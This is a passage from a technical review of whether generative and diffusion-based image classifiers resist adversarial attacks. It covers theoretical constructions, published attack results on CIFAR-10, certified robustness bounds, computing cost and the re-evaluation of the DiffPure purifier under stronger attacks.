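Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested that hope, beginning with theory. They constructed a case in which the model is almost exactly right and an attacker can still fool it without detection. It uses a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, with two shells around it:

- Members of class 0 lie in the ball with a small probability λ₁, and otherwise in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ.
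- Members of class 1 lie in the ball with a much smaller probability λ₂, and otherwise in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3.

The two classes are equally common, and the data are spread evenly within each region. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ, without the sharp step at radius 1.

That would be a serious error in two or three dimensions, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. For d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and Δ = 0.01, the inner ball holds only 1.01⁻³⁰⁷² of the larger ball's volume, or about 1 part in 2×10¹³. If λ₁ is 1 in 10,000 and λ₂ is 1 in a million, the model puts almost none of class 0 in the inner ball, where 1 in 10,000 members should be. It misclassifies only those members, so its accuracy is 99.995%. The KL divergence,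 the usual measure of distance between the true and modelled distributions, is below 0.003. Fetaya and colleagues require this divergence to be small in both directions.

Inside the ball, the correct posterior probability of class 0 is

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) = 99%

while the model's is

1 / (1 + λ₂ · 1.01³⁰⁷²) ≈ 0.000005%

The attacker takes a point of class 0 in the thin shell and moves it inwards by at most 0.01. The true label is still 0, but the model now assigns it to class 1 with near certainty. This works on almost every member of class 0, or about half of all the data. The model's density at the point also rises by a factor of about 20 million, so a test for low p(x) doesn't detect the attack. A test on p(x, y) doesn't either, because the point's density as a member of class 1 is also high.

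A mistake can occupy a region that real data hardly ever enters, yet lie within a tiny step of half the data. Such a region barely affects measures of average fit. The construction therefore shows that a good generative model is not guaranteed to resist attack. Photographs may or may not have this geometry, and Fetaya and colleagues ask whether the model or the data is at fault.

### How little the label matters

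Fetaya and colleagues found a more practical problem in the way these models learn. A generative classifier usually trains by lowering the average of

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

With ten equally common classes, the last term is only log 10, or 2.3, for a model that ignores the label. The first term is in the thousands, about 7,500 for CIFAR-10 at 3.5 bits per dimension. Training can therefore reduce the loss far more by modeling grass and sky slightly better than by learning to tell cats and dogs apart.

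Their flow had this weakness. With plain training, it reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Giving more weight to the classification term raised that to 83.2%, and keeping information about the label in a separate part of the code raised it to 84.0%, but both changes made the densities slightly worse. The pixel-by-pixel model reached only 25% accuracy with plain training.

The same imbalance weakens any test based on p(x, y). The correct label has a posterior probability of at least 99.999% if its log density exceeds that of each of the other nine labels by

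ln 10 + ln 99,999 ≈ 13.8

If the classifier is that sure a picture shows a cat, the picture's log density as a dog may be only 13.8 lower, out of 7,500. (Fetaya and colleagues give this gap as about 6, in base-10 logarithms.) The log densities of ordinary photographs differ from one another by far more, so a threshold loose enough to accept most real photographs will also accept the cat as a dog. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this on their test images, where the densities under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one overlapped almost completely.

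### An attack without gradients

They then attacked their flows with two methods, counting only the cases in which the classifier was wrong and the detector accepted the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find a small change to the image. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves step by step towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong.

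Fetaya and colleagues treated "not an image" as an eleventh label so that the attack would have to fool the detector as well as the classifier. The boundary attack then has to start from an image that the detector accepts, so they used a real picture from the target class. The table shows the results for two versions of the flow, with Euclidean perturbation limits of 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10.

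| Attack | Undetected successes on MNIST | Undetected successes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, against the classifier | 0–1% | 0% |
| Gradient-based, against classifier and detector | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary, against the classifier | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary, against classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted boundary attack succeeded every time within a budget that corresponds to a typical change of 0.6 brightness steps per value, even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of unaltered test images. Someone who had run only the gradient-based attack would have concluded that the defence stopped at least 94% of attacks. Li and colleagues had not tried the boundary attack on deep Bayes, so deep Bayes could have a similar weakness that their gradient-free attacks missed.

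On MNIST, the adapted attack never succeeded, but the models were still vulnerable. The simpler boundary attack was not designed to evade the detector, yet it did so on 36% to 43% of images. The adapted attack failed because it had to move from one digit to another through only images that the detector accepted.

To find out why such a path exists for photographs but not for digits, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes:

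x_α = (1 − α) x₀ + α x₁

As α went from 0 to 1, one image was gradually blended into another. On MNIST, the density dropped sharply between the two digits, and the whole path stayed above the detector's threshold for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs they combined, and every blend stayed above the threshold. The detector accepted a half-and-half mixture of a frog and a truck as a normal image. This agrees with Nalisnick and colleagues' finding about variance, since averaging two unrelated pictures makes the result greyer and so lowers its variance.

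To separate the difficulty of the labels from the difficulty of the images, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST with greyscale pieces of CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier still got 98% of the digits right, but blends between the classes no longer showed a drop in density, which matched the CIFAR-10 result. Detail unrelated to the label was evidently enough to remove the drop. The paper reported no attacks on these images, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the cause of the missing drop than about the cause of the missing robustness.

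### High accuracy and no robustness

Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models were only 84% accurate, so one could still blame their failure on poor generative models. Zimmermann and colleagues made that explanation much less plausible with a score-based classifier, a relative of the diffusion model. It was 95.04% accurate on unaltered images and modeled density better, at 3.11 bits per dimension compared with 3.53. It was also more accurate than the 92.9% reached by an earlier joint energy-based model, a single network that serves as both classifier and density model.

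The classifier is a single network that takes the label as an extra input. For each of the ten labels, it follows a smooth path from the image to pure noise and adds up how the density changes along the way. The attack has to differentiate through this whole process, and a single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on one processor. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the gradient without shortcuts and checked it against numerical estimates.

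They attacked only 216 images because the attack took so much computation. The classifier got none of them right, whether the attack used the per-pixel budget of 8/255 or a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

Adversarially trained convolutional networks do far better. The leading network at the per-pixel budget, with 75.28% accuracy, still scores 73.10% under an attack stronger than AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. For the Euclidean budget, Croce and colleagues report 82.32% for the best network at the time of their paper. Zimmermann and colleagues list 82.32% as the per-pixel result and 66.56% as the Euclidean one, apparently because they swapped the two columns.

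They also repeated the blending test on 500 pairs of images. This time the density was lower between the classes, as it should be. The model no longer had the flaw that Fetaya and colleagues found, but it still wasn't robust. High densities for blended images therefore can't be the general reason generative classifiers fail on photographs, though they may well have helped the boundary attack get past the earlier detector.

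However, the score-based model still assigned higher density to images when Zimmermann and colleagues blurred them or compressed them as JPEGs, even though its accuracy fell. They suggest that the model has learned that natural images contain little fine detail, so removing detail from any image raises its density. They did not test a rejection rule, so the 0% describes the classifier alone. The attack was not designed to keep p(x) high, so a detector might have caught some of the altered images, but it would then have faced adaptive attacks like those that defeated the flow's detector.

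### Explanations that remain

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance measures similarity well for digits but not for photographs. The guarantee of (d′ − d) / 2 supports this. A digit can be much closer to its best reconstruction as a 7 than to its best reconstruction as a 4. For a photograph, a decoder may reproduce the fur and background about equally badly whether it draws a cat or a dog, so d and d′ are nearly equal and the guarantee is close to zero. But this applies to classifiers that compare an image with a reconstruction, which the score-based model doesn't do.

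They also cite other researchers' hypothesis that a robust generative classifier needs a code with few dimensions. The score-based model's code has as many dimensions as the image. Li and colleagues had tested codes of 16 to 128 dimensions on MNIST. Smaller codes made the discriminative version more robust, helped one generative version slightly and had no clear effect on another. If anything, a small code seems to help both kinds of classifier, so it can't explain much of any difference between them.

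The small influence of the label is the most convincing of the explanations, because it still applies as models improve. At 3.11 bits per dimension, the log density of an image is still about −6,600, and a gap of 13.8 between labels is still enough for near certainty. A model can describe photographs very well and still get the small differences between labels wrong for images very close to the training data, because training never covers those images. This explains why modelling the image need not help, but not why such small changes are enough to close the gap, and discriminative networks are just as fragile without modelling any density.

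None of these studies attacked models of photographs that differed in only one of these respects, so the explanations remain hard to separate. Later work can test the hypothesis about small codes. If it is right, diffusion classifiers that work directly on pixels should be just as easy to fool, because they also keep every dimension of the image.

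## Are classifiers built from diffusion models more robust?

Published tests of diffusion classifiers count against the idea that robustness requires a code with few dimensions. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a plain diffusion classifier kept 35.94% accuracy, while the score-based classifier kept 0%. An extended version of the diffusion classifier, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), kept 75.67%. RDC's accuracy is about as high as that of the best adversarially trained network, so how hard the testers attacked it matters a great deal.

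### From predicting noise to choosing a label

A diffusion model doesn't give the density of an image exactly, but its errors in predicting noise give a lower bound:

log p(x|y) ≥ C − Σ wₜ E|n − n̂(xₜ, t, y)|²

Here n̂ is the network's prediction of the added noise n when it is given the label y, and wₜ is a weight for each noise level. The constant C is the same for every label. If we use the bound in place of the density and treat all labels as equally common, C cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving

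p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ)

where e_y is the weighted error under label y. This is the softmax function applied to the negative errors. In practice, the classifier does the following:

1. Pick a noise level, draw random noise and mix it into the image.
2. Run the network on the noisy image once for each label and record the squared error of each prediction.
3. Repeat this at other noise levels and average the errors for each label.
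4. Apply softmax to the negative averages.

Suppose the errors are 61 for "cat", 62.5 for "dog" and 66 for "truck". The classifier then assigns a probability of 81% to "cat", 18% to "dog" and less than 1% to "truck". Only the differences between the errors affect these probabilities, and those differences can be small compared with the errors themselves.

Random noise can easily hide such small differences. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* by giving the network the same noisy image under every label, so that no label had an easier image by chance. Eight noise levels were then enough to classify CIFAR-10 images without losing accuracy.

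The choice of weights matters even more. On 512 CIFAR-10 images without any attack, the weights that follow from the mathematical bound gave only 44.53% accuracy, while equal weights gave 85.76% and the weights used to train the network gave 94.92%. The weights from the bound rise steeply as the noise gets weaker, but the network needs little help from the label when the image is nearly clean. A working diffusion classifier therefore compares errors reweighted towards the noise levels where the label helps, rather than estimates of p(x|y).

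### An ideal model that resists every attack

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, the 2023 paper that introduced RDC, contains a theorem about the best possible network for a finite set of training images. Given a noisy image xₜ and a label y, the prediction with the smallest average error is

n̂ = (xₜ − √aₜ · x̄) / √(1 − aₜ)

where x̄ is a weighted average of the training images with that label. The images that best match the noisy input get the most weight. Subtracting this prediction from the true noise gives

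|n − n̂|² = aₜ / (1 − aₜ) · |x − x̄|²

The ideal classifier thus measures how far the input is from nearby training images of each class. At low noise levels, it gives nearly all the weight to the closest image.

This ideal classifier kept 100% accuracy under attack, which makes sense if the attacked images were among its training images. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, while two randomly chosen images are typically about 20 apart, so the altered image is still far closer to its original than to almost any other image.

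The ideal classifier would do badly on new photographs. Finding the closest training image pixel by pixel gives the right label for only about 35% to 40% of unseen CIFAR-10 images, so a score of 100% is plausible only for training images. A real diffusion model is useful because it departs from this ideal and learns patterns that carry over to new images. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better training would bring a real diffusion classifier closer to 100%, since a network that came very close to the ideal would have memorised its training data.

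The trained network kept 35.94%. Its training teaches it to predict noise in noisy versions of real photographs, but never tests those predictions on images that an attacker has altered. The attacker also doesn't have to make the predictions much worse. In the example above, changing the gap between "cat" and "dog" by 1.5 is enough to make them equal.

The figure for the plain classifier is probably more reliable than most figures for generative defences. The classifier adds up separate errors and never feeds the network its own output, so an attacker can compute the gradient without going back through a long chain of steps. The attacker still has to average over the random noise, but that only takes more time.

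The reason it did better than the score-based classifier is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong noise masks the attacker's changes while weak noise preserves accuracy. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 16 times larger than a change of 8/255 to a single value. But an attacker coordinates changes across all 3,072 values, which can move the image by up to 1.74 in the direction of the attack. The noise in that direction is still only 0.5, so the network could in principle detect the change easily. Only noise well above 1.74 would hide it. The reweighting probably also helps, because the score-based classifier added up the true change in density without giving extra weight to the noise levels where the label matters. No one seems to have tested the two explanations against each other.

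### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

RDC adds a step before classification. It searches near the input x for an image x′ whose noise the network can predict better without being given a label:

min over |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ η of E|n − n̂(x′ₜ, t)|²

Since a lower error means a higher bound on the density, this moves the image towards higher likelihood. The limit η keeps the image close to the input. The search resembles PGD, but each step makes the image more typical of the training data instead of increasing a classifier's loss. RDC then classifies x′ with the diffusion classifier.

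The developers tested RDC on 512 CIFAR-10 images against small changes to every pixel and against spatial distortion, which shifts parts of the picture slightly. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Classifier | Per-pixel changes, 8/255 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 70.90% | 2.93% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 35.94% | 93.55% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 75.67% | 89.45% |

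The adversarially trained network had learned to resist only changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. Spatial distortion can easily exceed that limit. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by half a pixel changes the pixels along it by about 128 steps. RDC was not trained on either attack, so "Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model" presents it as a defence against unanticipated attacks.

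Moving the image first raised accuracy under per-pixel attack from 35.94% to 75.67%. More than half of RDC's robustness in this test therefore comes from a step that acts like purification, not from comparing p(x|y) across labels. The 35.94% result is more relevant to whether generative classifiers are robust in themselves.

### Reasons for caution about the figures

RDC's score of 75.67% was measured on 512 images, so it has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points either way. Its lead of 4.77 points over the adversarially trained network amounts to about 24 images, which is modest evidence even though both were tested on the same images. No whole number of correct answers out of 512 gives 75.67% (387 would be 75.59% and 388 would be 75.78%), so the figure may be an average of several runs or a misprint. Newer adversarially trained networks have closed the gap. The best on RobustBench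 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% on the full set of 10,000 test images, and a sample of 512 is too small to show whether it or RDC is more robust.

A larger problem is that moving the input towards higher likelihood, which makes RDC more robust, also makes it harder to attack. Each move uses a gradient of the network, so an exact attack needs the gradient of a gradient, which takes much more memory and computation. The developers attacked the full method using the BPDA approximation, and computed exact gradients only for a version that makes a single move. That version kept 69.53% accuracy under attack.

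This result partly supports RDC. If the extra step merely hid the gradient, an attack using exact gradients on the one-step version should have lowered accuracy towards 35.94%, but accuracy stayed at 69.53%. That is still slightly below the adversarially trained network's 70.90%. The full version's remaining lead was measured with an attack that used approximate gradients, and nobody knows how much exact gradients would reduce it.

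There is a different reason to doubt the results for spatial distortion. The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% (479 of 512) on both distorted and unaltered images. A classifier that loses most of its accuracy to pixel changes of 8/255 is unlikely to be completely immune to distortion. The attack may have failed, perhaps because the random noise in the classifier made its gradient too erratic to follow. If so, RDC's 89.45% under the same attack is also weak evidence of robustness.

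An outside team could run the usual checks for a weak attack by removing the limit on distortion and trying distorted images that fooled the adversarially trained network.

### Tests by other researchers

No outside group appears to have published an adaptive attack on RDC. RobustBench's rules also exclude it, as they do most generative defences. The closest independent tests are of related systems.

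*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) built a diffusion classifier from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and reported accuracies of 79.52% and 81.18% on CIFAR-10 under two kinds of AutoAttack. It then applied adversarial training to this generative classifier, fine-tuning it on attacked images paired with their correct labels so that the error under the correct label would stay low. The fine-tuned version's accuracy was 82.81% when the attack limited the change to each pixel and 86.05% when it limited the Euclidean distance.

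These accuracies are much higher than RDC's, but the attack limits make them suspicious. Both attacks had a limit of 0.05, one per pixel and the other in Euclidean distance. The per-pixel limit is nearly 13 brightness steps, well above the usual 8, while the Euclidean limit is only a tenth of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. The per-pixel limit lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image at least 55 times as far as the Euclidean limit does, yet it lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only about 3 points more. An effective attack should have produced a much larger difference. The tests also used the "plus" version of AutoAttack, not the one for randomized models.

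Another re-test shows that random noise can make a classifier look more robust than it is. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) adds noise to an image, takes features from the middle of a frozen diffusion model and trains a small classifier on them. It reported good robustness without adversarial training, though less than that of the best adversarially trained networks. When *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) attacked this kind of classifier and averaged the gradient over many random draws, the classifier's robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. This classifier is discriminative, since it never compares p(x|y) across labels, so the result doesn't refute RDC. But RDC's noise is just as random, so a weak attack could overstate its robustness too.

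Researchers can also remove the randomness by using the same noise during the attack and the test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that this cut a diffusion purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9% to 23.7%. RDC's developers report no such test.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks on purifiers work mainly on the diffusion model. Supporters of diffusion classifiers sometimes blame purification's failure instead on the fragile discriminative classifier at the end, which a diffusion classifier doesn't need. If *DiffBreak* is right, removing that classifier leaves the attacks' main target in place.

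### What a proof can guarantee

A proof would settle the matter without any further attacks, at least for changes small enough for it to cover. Chen and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on RDC, proved that the output of a plain diffusion classifier can change only at a limited rate:

|p(y|x + δ) − p(y|x)| ≤ L · |δ|

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the most likely label leads the next by a margin m, the attacker has to lower one and raise the other until they meet, so the label can't change as long as

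|δ| < m / (2L)

The limit exists because of the added noise. Moving an image by a short distance moves the cloud of its noisy versions by the same distance, and if the cloud is much wider than the movement, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Any network with a bounded output then has nearly the same average over both. For an image with D values and T noise levels of standard deviation σₜ, the proof gives

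L = (1 / 2√2) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ wₜ/σₜ

For CIFAR-10, the term with D is 0.036 and the term beside it is 0.80, so larger images don't weaken the guarantee. Low noise levels weaken it because a small σₜ makes wₜ/σₜ large.

Even with the largest possible margin, m = 1, the guaranteed radius can't exceed 0.39. Real margins are far smaller, and with the usual weights the average radius was 0.0002. A radius that small covers no change that an ordinary image file could store, since one brightness step on one value is a distance of 0.0039. Equal weights raised the average to 0.009. Ignoring every noise level up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156, which would cover a change of about 0.7 brightness steps to every value.

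These radii are so small partly because the proof assumes that the output changes at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the altered one. Chen and colleagues caution that a larger guaranteed radius doesn't necessarily mean a more robust classifier. Dropping the low noise levels makes the proof easier but leaves the classifier with only very noisy images.

They obtained much larger radii with randomized smoothing, a general method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If a share p of the copies gets the winning label, no change smaller than

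R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.5, a vote of 84% guarantees a radius of 0.5, and a vote of 93% guarantees about 0.75. Unlike the constant L, this radius adapts to each image. Because the system estimates p from a finite number of votes, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

An ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so it can't classify noisy copies directly. Chen and colleagues derived a version that can handle them. It first uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image behind a noisy copy. It then adds more noise to the copy, uses the network to estimate the clean image again under each label, and picks the label whose estimates are closest to the first.

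The table shows the share of 512 images with a correct label and a guaranteed Euclidean radius of at least the stated size. DensePure, an earlier method, also starts with noisy copies, but it cleans them with a diffusion model and uses a discriminative network to assign the label.

| Guaranteed radius | CIFAR-10, smoothed diffusion classifier | CIFAR-10, DensePure | ImageNet at 64 × 64, smoothed diffusion classifier | ImageNet at 64 × 64, DensePure |
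|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% | 46.3% | 35.4% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% | 35.2% | 26.0% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% | 18.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion classifier did better than DensePure without its extra training data and with a tenth as many votes per image. But at a radius of 0.75, another earlier method had reached 52.4%, so the diffusion classifier improved on the best previous result by only about 2 points, which is less than the margin of error. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues had to retrain the competing methods for small images, so those comparisons are less reliable.

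Under attacks with the same Euclidean budget of 0.5, Croce and colleagues' leading adversarially trained network kept 82.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is higher than 70.7%, but 82.32% is an upper bound on robust accuracy and 70.7% is a lower bound.

The guarantee is also of little use for judging RDC. It applies to a different classifier, and a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table. The largest radius, 1.0, covers changing every value only if each changes by at most 4.6 brightness steps. Chen and colleagues expect the plain diffusion classifier to be more robust in practice than the smoothed one, but they can prove much less about it.

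### Computing cost

An ordinary classifier runs once per image, while a diffusion classifier runs once for every combination of label and noise level. With eight noise levels, a diffusion classifier needs 80 runs per image for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for ImageNet. RDC needs fewer runs because its network predicts the noise for all labels at once, but this requires training a new diffusion model instead of using an existing one.

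Proving robustness takes far more computation. To certify one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 labels, the network must run 100 million times, though the paper's count is ten times higher. For one ImageNet image, Chen and colleagues estimated about 3 million seconds, or 35 days, on a single graphics card. They cut this to about 28 hours by discarding labels early. After a few noise levels, their method drops any label whose error is well above the smallest, then uses the remaining runs on the labels that are left.

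The heavy computation is also why researchers often test only a few hundred images. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, designed a system that needs less computation so that they could evaluate it on the whole test set. It needs 27 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 14.26 trillion for a diffusion purifier and about 1.1 billion for ResNet-18.

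Mei and colleagues saved this computation by changing the task. They assigned each label a fixed picture that looks like random noise, chosen so that the pictures have nothing in common. The diffusion model learns to turn any photograph of a cat into the picture assigned to "cat" in a few steps, and the predicted label is the one whose picture is closest to the result. Since the model no longer has to draw realistic images, they could shrink it from 237 million to 9 million parameters. An extra term in the training loss pushes the result away from the pictures for other labels.

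Despite its name, this diffusion classifier is discriminative. It learns to produce a label from an image and provides no p(x|y) to compare, so its robustness isn't evidence for generative classification. Mei and colleagues report that it is more robust than both adversarially trained networks and earlier diffusion defences. However, their main comparison uses BPDA with averaging, which approximates gradients, although the model is probably small enough to differentiate through exactly. Its true robustness is therefore uncertain.

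### Shortcuts and changed conditions

Much recent work on generative classifiers concerns a different kind of robustness. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains few blond men, so a network that learns to recognise blond hair may rely partly on whether the person is a man, and then it does badly on blond men. A related problem, distribution shift, arises when images differ from the training images, for example because they come from another hospital.

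In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with several discriminative methods, including some designed to avoid shortcuts. They trained every model from scratch. The generative classifiers used diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text. An autoregressive model predicts each word, or piece of a word, from those before it. To classify a text, they tried each label in turn, putting a special symbol for it at the start of the text and adding up the log probabilities of everything after it. They then chose the label with the highest total.

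The table shows accuracy on ordinary test data and under the changed conditions. In most cases, the second figure is accuracy on the group where the shortcut fails. For the discriminative methods, each column shows the best result that any of them achieved.

| Benchmark | Discriminative, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | Discriminative, changed | Generative, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
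| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images from later years) | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best under changed conditions on all five benchmarks, though their lead on CelebA was less than a point. On CivilComments, they scored about 3 points higher than the other classifiers under changed conditions but almost 11 points lower on ordinary data.

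Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training signal. Once a discriminative network can label most training images with a shortcut, its loss on those images is low, so further training does little to teach it other features. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it also learns the bird's shape. It then tends to rely on whichever features agree with the label most consistently.

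That reasoning doesn't apply to adversarial attacks. An attacker searches all the permitted images for one that the network misclassifies, whereas a photograph of a blond man was not designed to exploit the network. Li and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial robustness doesn't bring robustness to distribution shift. Nor does robustness to distribution shift bring adversarial robustness. The score-based classifier handled blurred and noisy images slightly better than a discriminative network did, but it failed on attacked ones.

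Generative classifiers also differ in how well they resist changed conditions. In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built an image classifier from a visual autoregressive model. The model converts an image into 680 tokens, each taken from a fixed list of visual patterns, and arranges them in layers from coarse to fine. It then predicts each layer from the coarser ones and the label. One run per label gives the likelihood of the tokens directly, without averaging over noise.

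The first five layers contain only 55 tokens but are usually enough to rule out most labels. By ruling out labels this way, and with some fine-tuning to give the label more influence, the classifier came within 1 percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with 1/89 of the computation. It did not show the same resistance to distribution shift.

The paper's stated contributions don't address the classifier's resistance to attack, but one observation gives reason for concern. When the researchers added a little noise to an image's internal features, 69% of the tokens changed, although the picture reconstructed from them looked almost identical. They improved accuracy by averaging the likelihood over several such noisy versions. Like the thermometer encoding, the conversion to tokens has no useful gradient, so a fair test would need BPDA or an attack that uses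 no gradients.

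## Does adding a generative model make a discriminative classifier more robust?

A diffusion classifier replaces the discriminative network, but most developers keep that network and use a generative model to help it. The generative model can clean each input before classification, produce extra training images, supply features for a small classifier, or share one network with the classifier. Of these methods, only cleaning requires no change to an existing classifier, which is much of its appeal.

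### Adding noise and removing it again

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier. It processes an image in three steps:

1. Mix random noise into the image, as in the training of a diffusion model, but stop at an early step t.
2. Run the diffusion model from step t back to 0, removing a little noise at a time.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

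On CIFAR-10, t is usually 100 out of 1,000. With the standard noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The noise should overwhelm the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model should then reconstruct the picture without them. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases what the picture shows. *DiffAttack* (2023), which shares only its name with the attack on face matchers, found that accuracy on unaltered images fell as t grew, while robust accuracy was highest at a moderate t.

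The noise is less effective than comparing 43 with 8 suggests. As with diffusion classifiers, only the noise in the direction of the attack matters, and its standard deviation in that direction is a tenth of the distance that the attacker can move the image. The noise alone can't hide the attack, so the diffusion model has to remove most of the attack.

In the original tests, a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure in front of it kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The same kind of network keeps 0% without a defence. DiffPure also resisted spatial distortion much better than earlier defences did. Its developers acknowledged that it is too slow for real-time use and can't correct altered colours.

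### How stronger attacks lowered the figure

An exact attack has to compute the gradient through every denoising step. The simplest way is to store the network's internal values for all the steps at once, but that takes more memory than a graphics card has. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but only approximates the gradient.

Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backward from the last step. At each step, the attacker recomputes the internal values, uses them to compute the gradient and discards them. This takes more computation, but the memory for internal values no longer grows with the number of steps.

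*ADBM* (2024) and Du, Hill and Cai's *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) both combined checkpointing with PGD and averaged the gradient over many random draws. The MEFA paper tested two versions of the diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* went further and gave the attacker the exact random noise that the purifier would use. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks.

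| Test | Gradient | Attacker knows the noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | approximate | no | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | exact | no | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | exact | no | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, continuous-time model | exact | no | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues, discrete-step model | exact | no | 35.29% |
| *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* | exact | yes | 23.7% |
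| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | exact | yes | 16.8% |

The tests differ somewhat, and Du and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of about 510 images, so differences of 3 or 4 points are weak evidence. The fall from about 71% to about 45% is far too large to be due to chance. All of these figures are below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained network.

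Other purifiers did even worse. Du and colleagues attacked one built on an energy-based model, which assigns each image a number, called its energy, that is lower for more probable images. The purifier moves the input towards lower energy in many small random steps. Accuracy fell to 6.08% under the attack, although earlier tests with approximate gradients had made such purifiers look robust.

### One purification or many?

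DiffPure's output depends on random noise, so the same altered image may fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next. If an altered image fools the classifier on 30% of runs, an attacker who can submit it ten times will succeed at least once 97% of the time. If the system instead purifies the image many times and takes a majority vote, the attack almost never works.

Kassis and colleagues argue that gradient attacks work mainly on the diffusion model. They criticise earlier tests for checking only one random purification of each image, and conclude that purification "collapses" once testers account for the randomness and for repeated submissions. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also warn about repeated submissions, and add that averaging the gradient over all random draws can mislead an attack. Their method instead concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

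Testers can also overstate an attack's strength if they stop at the first random run in which the classifier fails and count that as a success, when a real attacker would get only one attempt. Du and colleagues therefore saved their altered images and purified each one again 50 times, averaging the classifier's outputs. Compared with a single purification, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Against a weaker attack, the same averaging raised robust accuracy from 55.49% to 61.57%. Averaging removes correct answers that were due to chance as well as chance errors, so whether it helps depends on whether the attack fools most of the runs.

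Whether to count repeated attempts depends on where the purifier is used. An attacker may have unlimited tries against a filter for uploaded pictures, but not against a system that locks an account after three failures.

### Giving the attacker the noise

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei examined why averaging over random draws isn't enough. The averaged attack targets the average purifier, but the test uses one particular random purifier, so they regard it as a transferred attack. The averaged attack's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with that of the best attack on a particular draw. Attacks built for two different draws had a similarity of 0.08.

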